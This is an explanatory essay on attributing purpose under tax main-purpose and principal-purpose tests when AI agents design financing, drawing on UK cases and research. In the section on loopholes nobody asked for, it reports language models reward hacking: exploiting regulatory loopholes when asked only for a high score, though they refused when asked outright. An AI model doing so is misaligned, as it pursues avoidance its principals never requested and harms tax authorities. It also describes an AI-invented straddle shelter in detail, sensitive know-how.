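# Attributing purpose to AI agents under main-purpose and principal-purpose tests

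## What purpose tests ask and whose purpose they might mean

A purpose test is a tax rule whose application depends on the purpose of a person or transaction. Most purpose tests are meant to stop avoidance by withdrawing a tax benefit (a relief, reduction or refund) from taxpayers who arranged their affairs to get it, while others in much the same position keep theirs. They usually apply when getting the benefit was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of what the taxpayer did, so lawyers call them main-purpose tests. The UK has had one in its rules on company borrowing since 1996. The standard form in tax treaties, which divide the right to tax cross-border income between two states, is the principal purpose test, or PPT. It now covers much of the world's treaty network, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

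These rules developed around human planners. An accountant or a lawyer proposes a structure, a board approves it, and years later a tribunal hears evidence about what those people were trying to achieve. An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little human direction. When a company lets one arrange its financing, the agent may choose a structure without anyone having told it to save tax. Few courts, if any, have ruled on such a case, so any extension of the existing decisions from human designers to AI agents is inference.

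### Why tax law asks about purpose

Tax statutes mostly work through precise conditions, and a taxpayer can meet every condition and still get a result the legislature never intended. Elliffe, in *Legal Perspectives on the Enactment and Interpretation of General Anti-Avoidance Tax Laws*, retells an example from the tax scholar Christine Osterloh-Konrad. Germany allows a deduction for interest on money borrowed to buy a flat for letting, but not on money borrowed to buy one's own home. Two families who want to live in the same new building buy identical flats and let them to each other. Both deduct the interest because they borrowed to buy a property that earns rent. But each is in effect deducting interest on its own home, which the legislature meant to disallow.

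Legislators could amend the rule to cover neighbours who swap flats, but a third family could then join the swap, and the rule would need amending again. Elliffe quotes Judith Freedman, another tax scholar, for the view that adding detail often creates more openings for avoidance than it closes, and Frederik Zimmer for the view that even perfect legislation would leave some. Many legislators have therefore added a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a domestic rule that lets the tax authority counteract abusive arrangements across a whole tax or tax system. An arrangement is the transaction, or series of steps, under examination. Elliffe points out that a GAAR is odd because it imposes tax that the ordinary provisions do not, precisely because the taxpayer complied with them.

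Purpose is only one test that countries use against tax avoidance. Elliffe reports a classification by Richard Krever that puts the GAARs of Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, South Africa, the UK and China among those that target transactions with the purpose of providing a tax benefit. The United States instead tests a transaction's economic substance, and France has a statutory doctrine of abuse of law.

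Tax rules test purpose because a rule that withdrew a relief whenever it saved tax would abolish the relief. Lady Justice Falk made this point in the Court of Appeal in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC* (2026), a dispute between the UK tax authority, HMRC, and an Irish company that had counted on a treaty exemption when it priced a debt claim. She reasoned that if legislation confers a tax advantage, the legislator cannot have meant a purpose rule to remove it every time it affects the economics of a deal. The UN Tax Committee's *Proposed General Anti-avoidance Rule* (2017), a draft commentary on the PPT, gives the example of a manufacturer that is choosing between three similar countries for a new plant and picks the only one that has a tax treaty with its home state. The treaty influenced the choice, but the manufacturer built the plant to expand its business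 and lower its costs, so the committee would let it keep the treaty benefits.

"Purpose" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. The first is the taxpayer's purpose, such as what the two families wanted from their swap. The second is the object and purpose of the rule, meaning what the legislator or the treaty partners wanted a relief to achieve, such as fair taxation of people who let property for a living. Many anti-avoidance rules require both, since they apply to a taxpayer who sought a benefit and used it in a way that conflicts with the reason for granting it. An AI agent complicates only the taxpayer's purpose, because Parliament's reasons for a relief are the same whoever designs the transaction.

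### Purpose, motive and effect

The standard English example concerns Miss Mallalieu, a barrister who claimed a tax deduction for the cost of replacing and cleaning the dark, sober clothing she wore in court. She could have the deduction only if she spent the money "wholly and exclusively" for her profession. Nobody disputed that she was thinking only of her profession when she bought the clothes. In 1983 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, nevertheless found that her spending had a second object, which was to provide her with warmth and decency.

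Her case separates three ideas. A motive is what moves a person to act, the reason she would give if asked. Miss Mallalieu's was the dress requirements of the bar. A purpose (English judges also say "object") is what the act is supposed to achieve. It overlaps with motive and can reach further, as hers did. An effect is whatever the act brings about, whether or not anyone aimed at it. Her purchases earned money for a shopkeeper and added to her wardrobe, but neither was her purpose.

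The hard cases are those where it is unclear whether a result is a purpose or only an effect. In *JTI Acquisition Company (2011) Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal repeated a summary by Lady Justice Falk. Under that summary, an effect is not necessarily a purpose even when it is inevitable, but some results are so bound up with an activity that they must count among its purposes, unless they are merely incidental. A tax saving that nobody asked for is certainly an effect. Whether it can also be a purpose depends on how closely it is bound up with the activity and whether it is merely incidental.

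The word "main" adds a further requirement, but a main purpose need not be the only one or the strongest. The UN Tax Committee reads "one of the principal purposes" in the same way. A person who sells a house for several good commercial reasons can still fall within the PPT if they first move to another country for the sake of its treaty.

### Subjective and objective tests

Purpose tests also differ in how a tribunal must determine purpose. Under a subjective test, the tribunal considers what the relevant people actually aimed to achieve, while under an objective test it considers what purpose a reasonable observer would infer from the facts.

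In Miss Mallalieu's case, a tribunal applying a subjective test would ask what she was trying to do. It would listen to her account but could look beyond it because, as the JTI judgment also records, asking the decision maker does not settle the matter. On an objective test, her account would matter less. The tribunal would consider the clothes, the customs of the bar and the other clothes she owned, and ask what an outsider would conclude from them.

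UK law on company borrowing uses a subjective test. The principal purpose test (PPT) is more objective. It lets a tax authority refuse a treaty benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude" from all the facts that obtaining the benefit was a principal purpose of the arrangement. According to the UN Tax Committee, the authority does not need conclusive proof of anyone's intent, but it should not lightly assume a tax purpose, and reviewing an arrangement's effects will not usually be enough to show one.

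In practice, subjective and objective tests draw on much the same evidence, since a tribunal that doubts a witness will turn to the emails and cash flows under either test. An objective test still considers people's aims. The UN committee's draft calls for an objective analysis of the "aims and objects of all persons involved" in setting up the arrangement or taking part in it. How a tribunal finds a purpose is separate from whose purpose it is looking for, so a rule can combine the two in any way, such as a subjective test covering many people or an objective test covering one.

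### Who could hold the purpose

Suppose a corporate group's AI agent designs a financing structure, and one of the group's companies signs the papers and claims the tax relief. A tribunal could consider the purposes of several people closely connected with the design.

- The taxpayer company, meaning the legal person that claims the benefit. It can decide things only through others, so naming the company leaves open whose aims become the company's.
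- The company's board. HMRC's *Corporate Finance Manual*, the tax authority's guidance to its own staff, treats the directors as the normal decision makers for a loan.
- The parent group. Its treasurer or finance director may have wanted the structure long before the subsidiary's directors heard of it. HMRC expects directors in a group to know why the group wants their company to act, and to be influenced by it. In a family company, the shareholders may play a similar part.
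- An outside adviser, such as an accounting firm, a law firm or an investment manager. In the Burlington case the tribunal located the Irish company's knowledge in an employee of its investment manager. HMRC also allows for the exceptional case in which directors have handed control to their advisers.
- The deployer's staff. The deployer is the company or person that sets an AI agent to work and adopts its output. Somebody there writes the instruction and chooses the optimisation target, the quantity that the agent is to maximise or minimise. This may be a junior analyst who knows a lot about cash management and nothing about treaties.
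- The software developer, who built or trained the agent for many customers and has probably never heard of this loan. A developer might, though, have advertised the product on the strength of the tax it saves.

These roles can belong to one person or to people on different continents. Corporate groups already divide them widely without any software. In the JTI case, Deloitte presented a nine-step plan, the American parent's head of tax worked out the savings, and the directors of a twelve-day-old UK company passed the resolutions.

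The AI agent itself is not on the list. As of early October 2026, no legal system appears to treat an AI system as a taxpayer or any kind of legal person. The nearest to an exception is a company law bill before the Argentine Senate. Its article 14 would create an "automated company", and articles 258 to 265 deal with decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on programmed rules (Infobae, *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas*, 2026).

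Press accounts differ on what the bill would do. Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, written for the news agency EFE, describes it as granting legal personality to artificial intelligence. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* gives a more careful description, in which the company would hold the rights, duties and assets, and the program running it would hold none. On that reading, the bill would create a new type of company in Argentina without making the program a legal person.

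Such a company could still complicate a purpose test. According to researchers at the University of Buenos Aires cited by iProfesional, the bill as first sent to Congress would have let AI agents fill a company's board. A rule that treats the directors' purpose as the company's would then have no human director to apply to. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer whom Pessarini interviewed, raises the related problem of how to establish malice or intent in liability law when the actors are algorithms without a will. These problems may never arise in Argentina, because in August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced changes that would require responsible humans. According to legal commentary reported by The Next Web (2026), the draft already held directors responsible for any AI system they configure or supervise.

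*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presents a plan to test an "artificial intelligence company" in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial under official supervision, in the state where many American companies incorporate. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are hardly neutral, since one is Delaware's Secretary of State and the other runs an AI business. AI agents would manage the company's business, and legislation is not likely until next year (Jenkins, 2026). Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws against AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the California Law Review, examines these laws.

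For now, the purpose considered under a purpose test must be that of a human being, a company that acts through human beings, or the arrangement itself.

### Whom the rules name

Legislators have made different choices about whose purpose counts, sometimes within the same treaty. In 1976, the interest article of the UK-Ireland treaty denied relief if the debt "was created or assigned mainly for the purpose of taking advantage" of the article and without genuine commercial reasons. The clause named no one who had to hold that purpose. A 1998 protocol replaced it with a clause about the purposes of "any person concerned" with creating or assigning the debt, and dropped the reference to commercial reasons. When a debt was assigned, the seller's purposes could now matter as well as the buyer's, even though only the buyer would claim the relief.

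Section 442 of the UK's Corporation Tax Act 2009 is narrower. It concerns the purposes for which "the company" is party to a loan. The table compares these two rules with four others. Wording outside quotation marks is paraphrased.

| Rule | What it governs | Whose purpose it names |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Corporation Tax Act 2009, s 442 | Deductions for company borrowing | "the company" |
| UK-Ireland treaty, Art 12(5), 1998 wording | Treaty relief on interest | "any person concerned" with creating or assigning the debt |
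| PPT: OECD Model, Art 29(9); Multilateral Instrument, Art 7 | Treaty benefits generally | The arrangement or transaction |
| South Africa, Income Tax Act 1962, s 80A | GAAR | The arrangement |
| EU Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, Art 6 | GAAR for corporate tax | The arrangement |
| Australia, Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, s 177D | GAAR | Persons who entered into or carried out the scheme |

The OECD Model in the third row is the template states use to negotiate most of their tax treaties. The Multilateral Instrument is a single agreement that amended many existing treaties at once, adding the PPT to them.

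### A loan through a treaty state

For example, a parent company lends €100 million at 5% to a borrower abroad, so the borrower owes €5 million of interest a year. The parent's home state has no tax treaty with the borrower's state, so the borrower must deduct withholding tax from the interest and pay it to its own government. At 15%, the tax is €750,000 a year, and the parent receives €4.25 million.

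The parent has given its treasury work to an AI agent, which routes the loan through a subsidiary in a third state that does have a treaty with the borrower's state. That treaty reduces the withholding tax to zero. The subsidiary costs €120,000 a year to run. Assume that it is the real owner of the interest for treaty purposes and that no other tax arises on the way back to the parent. The group then keeps €4.88 million a year instead of €4.25 million, a net saving of €630,000. On these figures, the route saves money on any loan above €16 million, because the withholding tax saved, 0.75% of the principal (15% of 5%), then exceeds the running cost.

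Human planners have long used structures like this. In one of the UN Tax Committee's examples, a company without treaty protection moves a loan to its subsidiary in a treaty state in return for promissory notes with a slightly lower interest rate. The committee would deny the treaty benefit if the facts show that gaining it was one of the parent's principal purposes in moving the loan. The Court of Appeal considered a similar hypothetical in the Burlington case. The judges thought the treaty's purpose test would plainly have applied if the Cayman seller had set up an Irish subsidiary and passed the debt claim to it on terms that brought the money back. This hypothetical too assumed that the seller had chosen the subsidiary for its tax position.

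With an AI agent that assumption may fail. Much depends on what the parent's staff told the agent to do, and there are three versions of the instruction:

(a) Cut the withholding tax on the loan.

(b) The objective is to minimise the after-tax cost of funding. Withholding tax is then one of several costs in the calculation, along with fees and the expense of running the subsidiary.

(c) The agent's objective is to fund the borrower as fast as possible, and its score doesn't include tax. It picks the subsidiary because, for example, the subsidiary already has a bank account and standing loan documents in the borrower's country and can pay out within a day.

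The loan, the subsidiary and the €630,000 are the same in all three versions. A tax inspector who saw only the contracts and bank statements could not tell which instruction the agent had received.

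## How AI systems design tax arrangements and where the goal comes from

A tax goal can reach an AI system in three ways. A person may supply it in the instruction, as in version (a) of the loan example. It may be built into the task or software, which then rewards lower tax whatever the user types, as with the after-tax cost in version (b). Or the model may generate the goal while pursuing another one. Suppose the agent in version (c), which is scored only on speed, finds that payments subject to withholding tax need an extra filing that takes two weeks, so it searches for an untaxed route. The agent is now looking for a tax saving that nobody requested, which it was not doing when it picked the subsidiary for its bank account.

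"Goal" here means whatever steers a system's search. Whether such a goal can count as a purpose in law is a separate question.

### Language models and known tax shelters

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would read all of US tax law and find combinations of rules that save tax. It was intended for the government. A judge's clerk could upload a draft opinion, or congressional staff a draft bill, to learn whether it would create a new tax shelter. The main difficulty was scale, because even schemes that combine only two of 100,000 statutes, regulations, rulings and cases would involve about five billion possible pairs.

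One method they sketched was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards. Their simulated taxpayers could take any legal action to maximise net worth. That goal doesn't mention tax, but it includes reducing tax, because tax reduces net worth. They also worried that large accounting firms would be the first to develop such tools, and asked the US government to make taxpayers report any strategy found with AI tools that the public cannot use. US law already makes some transactions reportable because of how they came about, for instance when an adviser asks the client to keep the details confidential.

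By 2025, large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, were advanced enough to test. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) examined them using a dataset of 36 US tax strategies, also called Shelter Check. Of these strategies, 29 come from the official register of "listed transactions" kept by the US tax authority, the IRS, four from court decisions, two from drafting flaws in the 2017 tax act and one from an IRS news release. These sources don't explain in detail how the strategies work, so a tax expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each one.

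Each file contains the relevant legal texts, the background facts, the goals, the steps, and an analysis of why the steps arguably work. In strategy 1, a foreigner owns an asset with a tax cost of $100 that is now worth $20. The goals are to have an American taxpayer claim the $80 loss and to leave the foreigner with property rights still worth $20. Five steps, using a trust and a subtrust, transfer the loss to the American taxpayer. The researchers wrote the goals in every file, and one of them is always to minimise the taxpayer's tax.

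Some tasks asked models whether a strategy was "viable", meaning it had a reasonable basis in law, or "correct", meaning it would hold up in court. Under US rules, a reasonable basis may spare a taxpayer who discloses the strategy from penalties. The researchers then repeated the test with one step changed so that the scheme could not work. In strategy 1, the change gives a key power over the subtrust to the foreigner instead of the American, so the American gets no loss. A competent expert would reject all 36 altered versions.

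| Model | Original strategies judged viable | Original strategies judged correct | Altered strategies judged viable | Altered strategies judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

All figures are out of 36, and the models did not see the experts' legal analysis. The researchers kept rewording the altered steps until the first three models all scored zero, so the zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look. They did not do this for viability, where the same three models accepted between a third and just over half of the schemes that could not work.

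Other tasks tested whether models could design tax strategies. The researchers removed one step from a strategy and asked a model to fill the gap. They did this for 144 different steps, each with zero, one and two worked examples in the prompt. In the best runs, the models reproduced the missing step slightly more than half the time. For the hardest task, the researchers gave two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only the legal texts, the background and the goals, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert graded the 72 answers from 0 to 3. An answer could earn a 3 even if it differed completely from the known scheme, provided it worked under the legal texts supplied, met the goals and made commercial sense. o1-preview earned 11 top marks out of 36 and averaged 1.47, while Claude earned seven and averaged 1.23.

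Both of those models date from 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can design. More recent tests do not establish this either. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with about 7,300 samples, concentrates on interpreting tax law, calculating tax and assessing compliance.

### The strategy that o1-preview invented

One of o1-preview's top-scoring answers appeared to be new. It uses a common trust fund (a pooled investment fund run by a bank) and a straddle (a pair of financial positions in which one gains what the other loses). The taxpayer becomes the fund's largest participant. The fund closes the losing position first and passes the loss to its participants. The other participants then pay in more money, so their shares grow and the taxpayer's shrinks. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning position, and most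 of the gain goes to the others.

Suppose one position loses $1 million and the other gains $1 million, and the taxpayer's share of the fund falls from 80% to 30% after the losing position is closed but before the winning one is. The fund breaks even, but the taxpayer reports a loss of $800,000 and a gain of $300,000, which leaves a net loss of $500,000 to set against other income. Closing both positions within one tax year is meant to get around Congress's restrictions on straddles.

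Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier trace of the strategy. They could not rule out that o1-preview had seen private planning papers in training, though they thought it unlikely. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) reproduces part of a later article in which the same researchers call the strategy "probably a loser in court" and likely a reportable transaction. This assessment is less favorable than the expert's top mark, but the expert was grading against the legal texts in the prompt, and a court could also draw on the rest of tax law.

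The researchers took the prompt's goals and legal texts from strategy 17, a known scheme that also used common trust funds and straddles, so o1-preview invented at most the steps. They had to supply the goals and texts because, as they point out, even the most creative human adviser can do little with the request "Create a tax strategy".

### A planner that searches translated law

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a system that relies much less on a language model. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, they turned legal provisions into rules that a computer can execute and then searched them. Their case study was the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a structure that multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax on income from intellectual property.

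The search starts from an American company that owns a technology patent. At each step the planner can create a subsidiary, license the patent to another group company, or transfer ownership of it. Rules written in the programming language Prolog determine when an action is allowed and which tax reliefs follow, and each rule is labelled with its legal source. A group company that owns or licenses the patent earns a fixed revenue in each country where it operates: $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. A licensor can charge 90% of the licensee's revenue, which moves income between countries. If several tax reductions apply, the program takes the largest.

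The planner scores each plan with a utility function:

u = p − φ

Here p is the group's profit after tax and φ is the cost of setting up the structure. The search favours short plans at first, then gives increasing weight to plans with a high u.

The researchers compared only the plans in which the group earned revenue in all four countries. Every such plan brings in the same $1,130 million, and payments between group companies cancel out. If T is the total tax, then p = 1,130 − T (in millions of dollars), so u = 1,130 − T − φ. The planner can therefore raise u only by cutting tax or by spending less on the structure (φ). The formula contains no instruction to avoid tax, but a human chose a target that leaves the planner little else to improve. Reducing tax is therefore a built-in goal, close to version (b) of the loan.

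The plans' scores fell into distinct groups with sharp drops between them, so the choice of structure did make a difference to tax. Plans in the most profitable group applied each of two Dutch provisions on dealings with low-tax jurisdictions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or fewer in the other groups. A second program then looked for what the high-profit plans had in common. It found the core of the historical scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which sublicenses it to others.

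The planner rediscovered a famous loophole under favourable conditions, since the researchers had selected a small set of laws already known to contain it. They also concede that language models, even larger ones, are not yet good enough at translating law into formal rules. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, detected an inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods.

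Someone must also state the goal of this kind of planner in advance, as the formula u. Without u, the search would only favour shorter plans. It could still list lawful structures, but it would have no basis for selecting the Dutch route over any other. Anyone who reads the formula can see whether it includes tax. A language model, by contrast, can work from an ordinary sentence that doesn't mention tax.

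### Loopholes that nobody asked for

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested something closer to a model that turns to avoidance by itself. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations that the authorities later amended to close loopholes. For these 32, the researchers gave a language model the rules from before the amendments and the scoring criteria, and asked for a high-scoring strategy without telling it to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the outcome of each strategy and scored it, and the first model learned from the scores. Whenever a loophole worked, the system added a new rule against it.

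After ten rounds of six attempts, the model had found loopholes matching an average of 61% of the real amendments. The figure was 80% in the environment on base erosion and profit shifting, in which multinationals move profits to low-tax jurisdictions. The researchers tried to restrain the search by changing the training settings, but the tax figure stayed between 60% and 100%. Even without training, 60 attempts by the original model covered 54% of the amendments across the 32 environments. This lower figure may be more relevant to the many companies that will deploy agents without retraining them.

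In an airline environment, the goal of saving money came from the score, which gives a traveller one point for every dollar saved and fifty for arriving. The model proposed the tricks for doing so, such as buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. The source of the goal is less clear in the tax result, because Liu and colleagues do not print that environment's scoring criteria. The criteria may have rewarded low tax directly, or only profit.

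These results call for caution because the whole experiment was a simulation, and a language model judged whether each strategy matched a real amendment, although it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The model that produced the strategies may also have read about the historical loopholes in its training data. Memory probably doesn't explain everything, since that model also found 52% of the loopholes planted in 20 invented worlds.

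Models often refused when asked outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but they almost never refused when asked for a high score, even though the strategies they produced still exploited loopholes. A company could therefore get an avoidance scheme from an instruction that looks entirely innocent. How much legal weight the innocent wording carries depends on the purpose tests.

None of these experiments reproduces version (c), where the target has nothing to do with tax. Whether an agent would generate a tax goal in that version is still conjecture.

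### Advising and executing

The systems in these experiments wrote strategies or ranked plans, but none formed a company, signed a loan or filed a return. A tool that advises gives its proposal to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent that executes takes the steps itself, with or without a human approving the result.

The difference affects where a human tax purpose could enter. Suppose the treasury agent in version (c) only advises, and it notes in its proposal that the subsidiary would save €630,000 a year. A finance director who approves the loan for that reason has introduced a tax aim that the instruction lacked. If the agent executes the loan unsupervised, there may be no human input after the instruction.

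Commercial tools for advisers already have tax goals built in. Thomson Reuters' *Ready to Advise strategies* is a catalogue for a product that helps professionals advise individual American taxpayers. One entry, "Digital Asset Gain & Tax Minimization", is for clients who invest in digital assets, and another describes a charitable giving plan that "maximizes tax benefits". An adviser who uses such a catalogue hardly needs to state a tax aim. Such a product is still very different from an agent that arranges a multinational's financing.

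None of these works documents a taxpayer using an avoidance scheme that an AI system devised. o1-preview produced its strategy in an experiment. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such scheme exists, because advisers guard their planning closely and tax returns are confidential. Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an accounting or law firm might already have built the technology and kept it secret.

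## Tests of the taxpayer company's own purpose

Under the unallowable-purpose rule in sections 441 and 442 of the UK's Corporation Tax Act 2009, a company can lose the deduction for interest on a loan because of its reasons for borrowing. The test is subjective and concerns only the borrowing company's purpose. If an AI agent in a parent company's treasury designs a loan that saves tax, the agent's goal does not by itself determine whether the interest is deductible, because a tribunal has to find that the borrower had an unallowable purpose. UK judges have explained in some detail how a company can take on a purpose from someone else's plan.

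### The four steps of the rule

A UK company normally deducts the interest on its borrowing from its taxable profits. If the deduction is larger than the profits, the company can often pass the excess to another UK company in its group through group relief. A tribunal takes four steps to decide whether section 441 blocks the deduction.

1. It identifies the purposes for which the company is party to the loan. They may differ from the group's reasons for setting the company up, and they can change while the loan is running.
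2. It decides whether one of those purposes is to secure a tax advantage, for the company or for anyone else. "Tax advantage" is the statute's term for a tax benefit.
3. It decides whether that purpose is the main purpose or one of the main purposes. A lesser tax purpose counts as an ordinary commercial purpose and does no harm.
4. It works out how much of the interest is attributable to the unallowable purpose on a "just and reasonable apportionment". The company loses the deduction for that part only.

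All four steps appear in the Court of Appeal's *Kwik-Fit Group Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Speedy 1, a holding company in the Kwik-Fit group, had about £48 million of past losses that only it could use, and the group's tax manager expected this to take about 25 years. In 2013 the group rearranged its internal loans so that other group companies owed more money to Speedy 1, and raised the interest on those loans to 5% above LIBOR, then a benchmark rate for bank lending. The borrowers could deduct the extra interest, while Speedy 1 paid no tax on it because the old losses covered it. Speedy 1 used up the losses in under three years.

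The First-tier Tribunal, which hears UK tax appeals first, found that the borrowers' directors had read and understood papers explaining the plan. The borrowers still had a commercial purpose because they needed their existing loans for their businesses, but by agreeing to the higher rate they had also acquired a main tax purpose. On these loans the tribunal disallowed only the extra interest. One borrower owed £160.2 million at 0.74%, or about £1.2 million a year. At 5%, before adding LIBOR, the interest would be £8 million, so at least £6.8 million a year could be disallowed and £1.2 million would remain deductible. Two of the companies had also taken on new loans just to help with the reorganisation, and the tribunal disallowed all the interest on those. HMRC capped the total disallowance at the amount of Speedy 1's old losses. The Court of Appeal upheld the outcome, according to *CFM38167*,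 a page on the leading cases in HMRC's *Corporate Finance Manual*.

An unallowable purpose need not involve tax. Section 442 covers any purpose that is not among the company's own business or commercial purposes, and a main purpose of securing a tax advantage is one example. Solicitors Journal's *Swiss Centre Limited v HMRC* describes a company that had guaranteed a debt for the benefit of a wider group. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, said that section 441 would have denied the company's loss for that reason, even if the loss had otherwise qualified. Unlike the treaty clause explained in Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management*, the statute does not also require that the company used a relief contrary to the relief's object and purpose.

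### How a company comes to have a purpose

A company has no mind, so applying a subjective test means looking at the minds of people connected with it. The leading authority is *IRC v Brebner*, a 1967 House of Lords decision on whether obtaining a tax advantage was one of the main objects of certain transactions. Lord Pearce treated the object as a matter of subjective intention, in a passage the Court of Appeal quotes in its JTI judgment. He said that a company cannot form an intention apart from the directors who govern its policy and the shareholders who vote for its resolutions. He derived the object from the intentions and acts of the members of the group, and thought it unrealistic to look for it separately at each step of their plan.

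The Lords upheld a finding that tax was not a main object in that case. Lord Upjohn explained that if a genuine commercial transaction can be carried out in two ways, a company that chooses the one with less tax does not necessarily have tax avoidance as a main object, since any sensible businessman would do the same.

Under the modern position, as the Court of Appeal stated it in *Kwik-Fit*, a company's purpose is the subjective purpose of the relevant decision makers, generally the board of directors. An exception, from the Court of Appeal's decision in *BlackRock HoldCo 5 LLC v HMRC* (2024), applies where others have bypassed the board or the board is effectively acting on instruction.

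The BlackRock case arose from the American asset manager's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009. The accounting firm Ernst & Young suggested using a UK entity to buy the American part of the business, because the UK was generous with deductions for interest. BlackRock set up LLC5, a Delaware company run from London. According to the Court of Appeal, LLC5 borrowed $4 billion from its parent and took preference shares in the group company that made the purchase. LLC5 had almost no control over that company. It had no taxable income, so it gave its interest deductions to UK companies in the group without charge.

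LLC5's four directors met for about 45 minutes. BlackRock's regional head of tax told them to ignore any UK tax advantage, since LLC5 would gain nothing from it. One director later testified that he had followed this advice, and that the purchase would have gone ahead even if the tax benefit had disappeared at the last minute. The First-tier Tribunal believed him but still found a main tax purpose, because the deduction was an inevitable consequence of the loan.

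Lady Justice Falk thought this reasoning was wrong, though she reached the same result. She drew six propositions from the earlier cases, including Miss Mallalieu's:

(a) Except in obvious cases, finding a purpose involves an inquiry into the subjective intentions of the relevant actor.

(b) An effect is not necessarily a purpose, even if it is inevitable.

(c) Subjective intentions can extend beyond conscious motives.

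(d) A motive is not necessarily the same as a purpose.

(e) Certain results are so tightly bound up with an activity that they count as purposes of it, unless they are merely incidental.

(f) The tribunal that finds the facts decides what the purpose was, and it cannot do so simply by asking the decision maker.

The First-tier Tribunal had relied on the idea in (e). But interest on a company's loan normally brings tax relief, and directors normally take that into account when they decide how to raise money. If an inevitable deduction were enough, any loan with a large enough deduction would have a main tax purpose. Falk held that something more was needed, and found it in LLC5's reason for borrowing, which was tax. LLC5 had no other function, the group would not otherwise have put a UK company into an American chain of ownership, and the directors' briefings had mostly been about tax.

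The directors had acted properly in ignoring tax when they considered whether the loan was good for LLC5, but that is a different question from why LLC5 took the loan. LLC5 also had a commercial main purpose, because it expected its dividends to exceed its interest comfortably. It still lost the whole deduction. The court attributed all the interest to the tax purpose, because nobody would have decided on these loans without the tax advantage. The Kwik-Fit borrowers did better on their old loans, which they had taken out for business reasons before anyone thought of the tax plan.

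According to Slaughter and May's *A new chapter in the unallowable purpose tale*, the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in these two cases and in JTI, so all three rulings are final.

### The JTI loan

JTI is the closest human parallel to a financing designed by an AI agent, because the board that borrowed the money had little to do with designing the loan. Joy Global, an American maker of mining machinery, agreed on 13 May 2011 to buy a Texas manufacturer, LeTourneau, for $1.1 billion. On 2 June its adviser Deloitte presented a structure for the purchase. The group would first borrow $500 million from a bank. The nine steps that followed, as listed in the Upper Tribunal's *JTI Acquisitions Company (2011) Limited v HMRC* (2023), were:

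1. Joy Technologies, an American subsidiary, forms a new UK company.
2. The parent puts $550 million into Joy Technologies.
3. The parent lends Joy Technologies another $550 million at interest.
4. Joy Technologies puts $50 million into the UK company as share capital.
5. Joy Technologies provides the UK company with $500 million free of interest.
6. Joy Technologies lends the UK company $550 million at interest.
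7. The UK company buys LeTourneau for $1.1 billion.
8. Joy Technologies forms a finance company in the Cayman Islands.
9. Joy Technologies transfers the $550 million loan to the Cayman company, which from then on receives the interest.

The tax saving came from the loan in step 6, which gave the group a deduction in the UK with no matching taxable income in any other country. The UK company could deduct the interest and pass the deductions to other UK companies in the group. The Cayman Islands did not tax the interest. The United States did not tax it either, because its rules allowed the group to treat the UK and Cayman companies as parts of a single American business and ignore payments between them.

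Patrick O'Brien, the group's head of tax, told the chief financial officer, Michael Olsen, that the UK saving in the first full year would be about 13 times Deloitte's fee. He then circulated a "Tax Planning Matrix" that projected a saving of $6.325 million a year, equal to 23% tax on 5% interest on $550 million. On 8 June the group formed the UK company, with Olsen and two executives of the group's existing UK business as directors. The same day an accountant in that business wrote to one of the directors that the plan appeared to be "solely for tax planning".

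The papers for the directors' first board meeting originally included the matrix, but a member of the parent's tax team asked the company secretary to resend the papers without it. On 16 June the parent's chief executive wrote to the directors, asking them to consider the purchase on its own merits and to ignore any wider benefit to the group. The First-tier Tribunal found that he had sent this letter at the direction of someone at Deloitte, to give the impression that the board was free to make an informed decision. It also found that the tax team had removed the matrix to hide the fact that tax was driving the plan. Neither measure kept the calculation from the directors, since all three had already received it.

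The board approved the loan on 20 June. From 2012, the company claimed deductions for just over £40 million of interest, worth about £9 million in tax. HMRC disallowed them, and the company lost at every level.

The company mainly argued that it had borrowed the money to buy LeTourneau, and that if its parent had chosen a UK buyer for tax reasons, those reasons were the parent's own. The First-tier Tribunal found that there had been no genuine decision-making in the UK and that the decision makers were at the parent. The Upper Tribunal did not go as far, accepting that the board's decision was valid and that the directors could formally have refused, but it saw no real possibility that they would.

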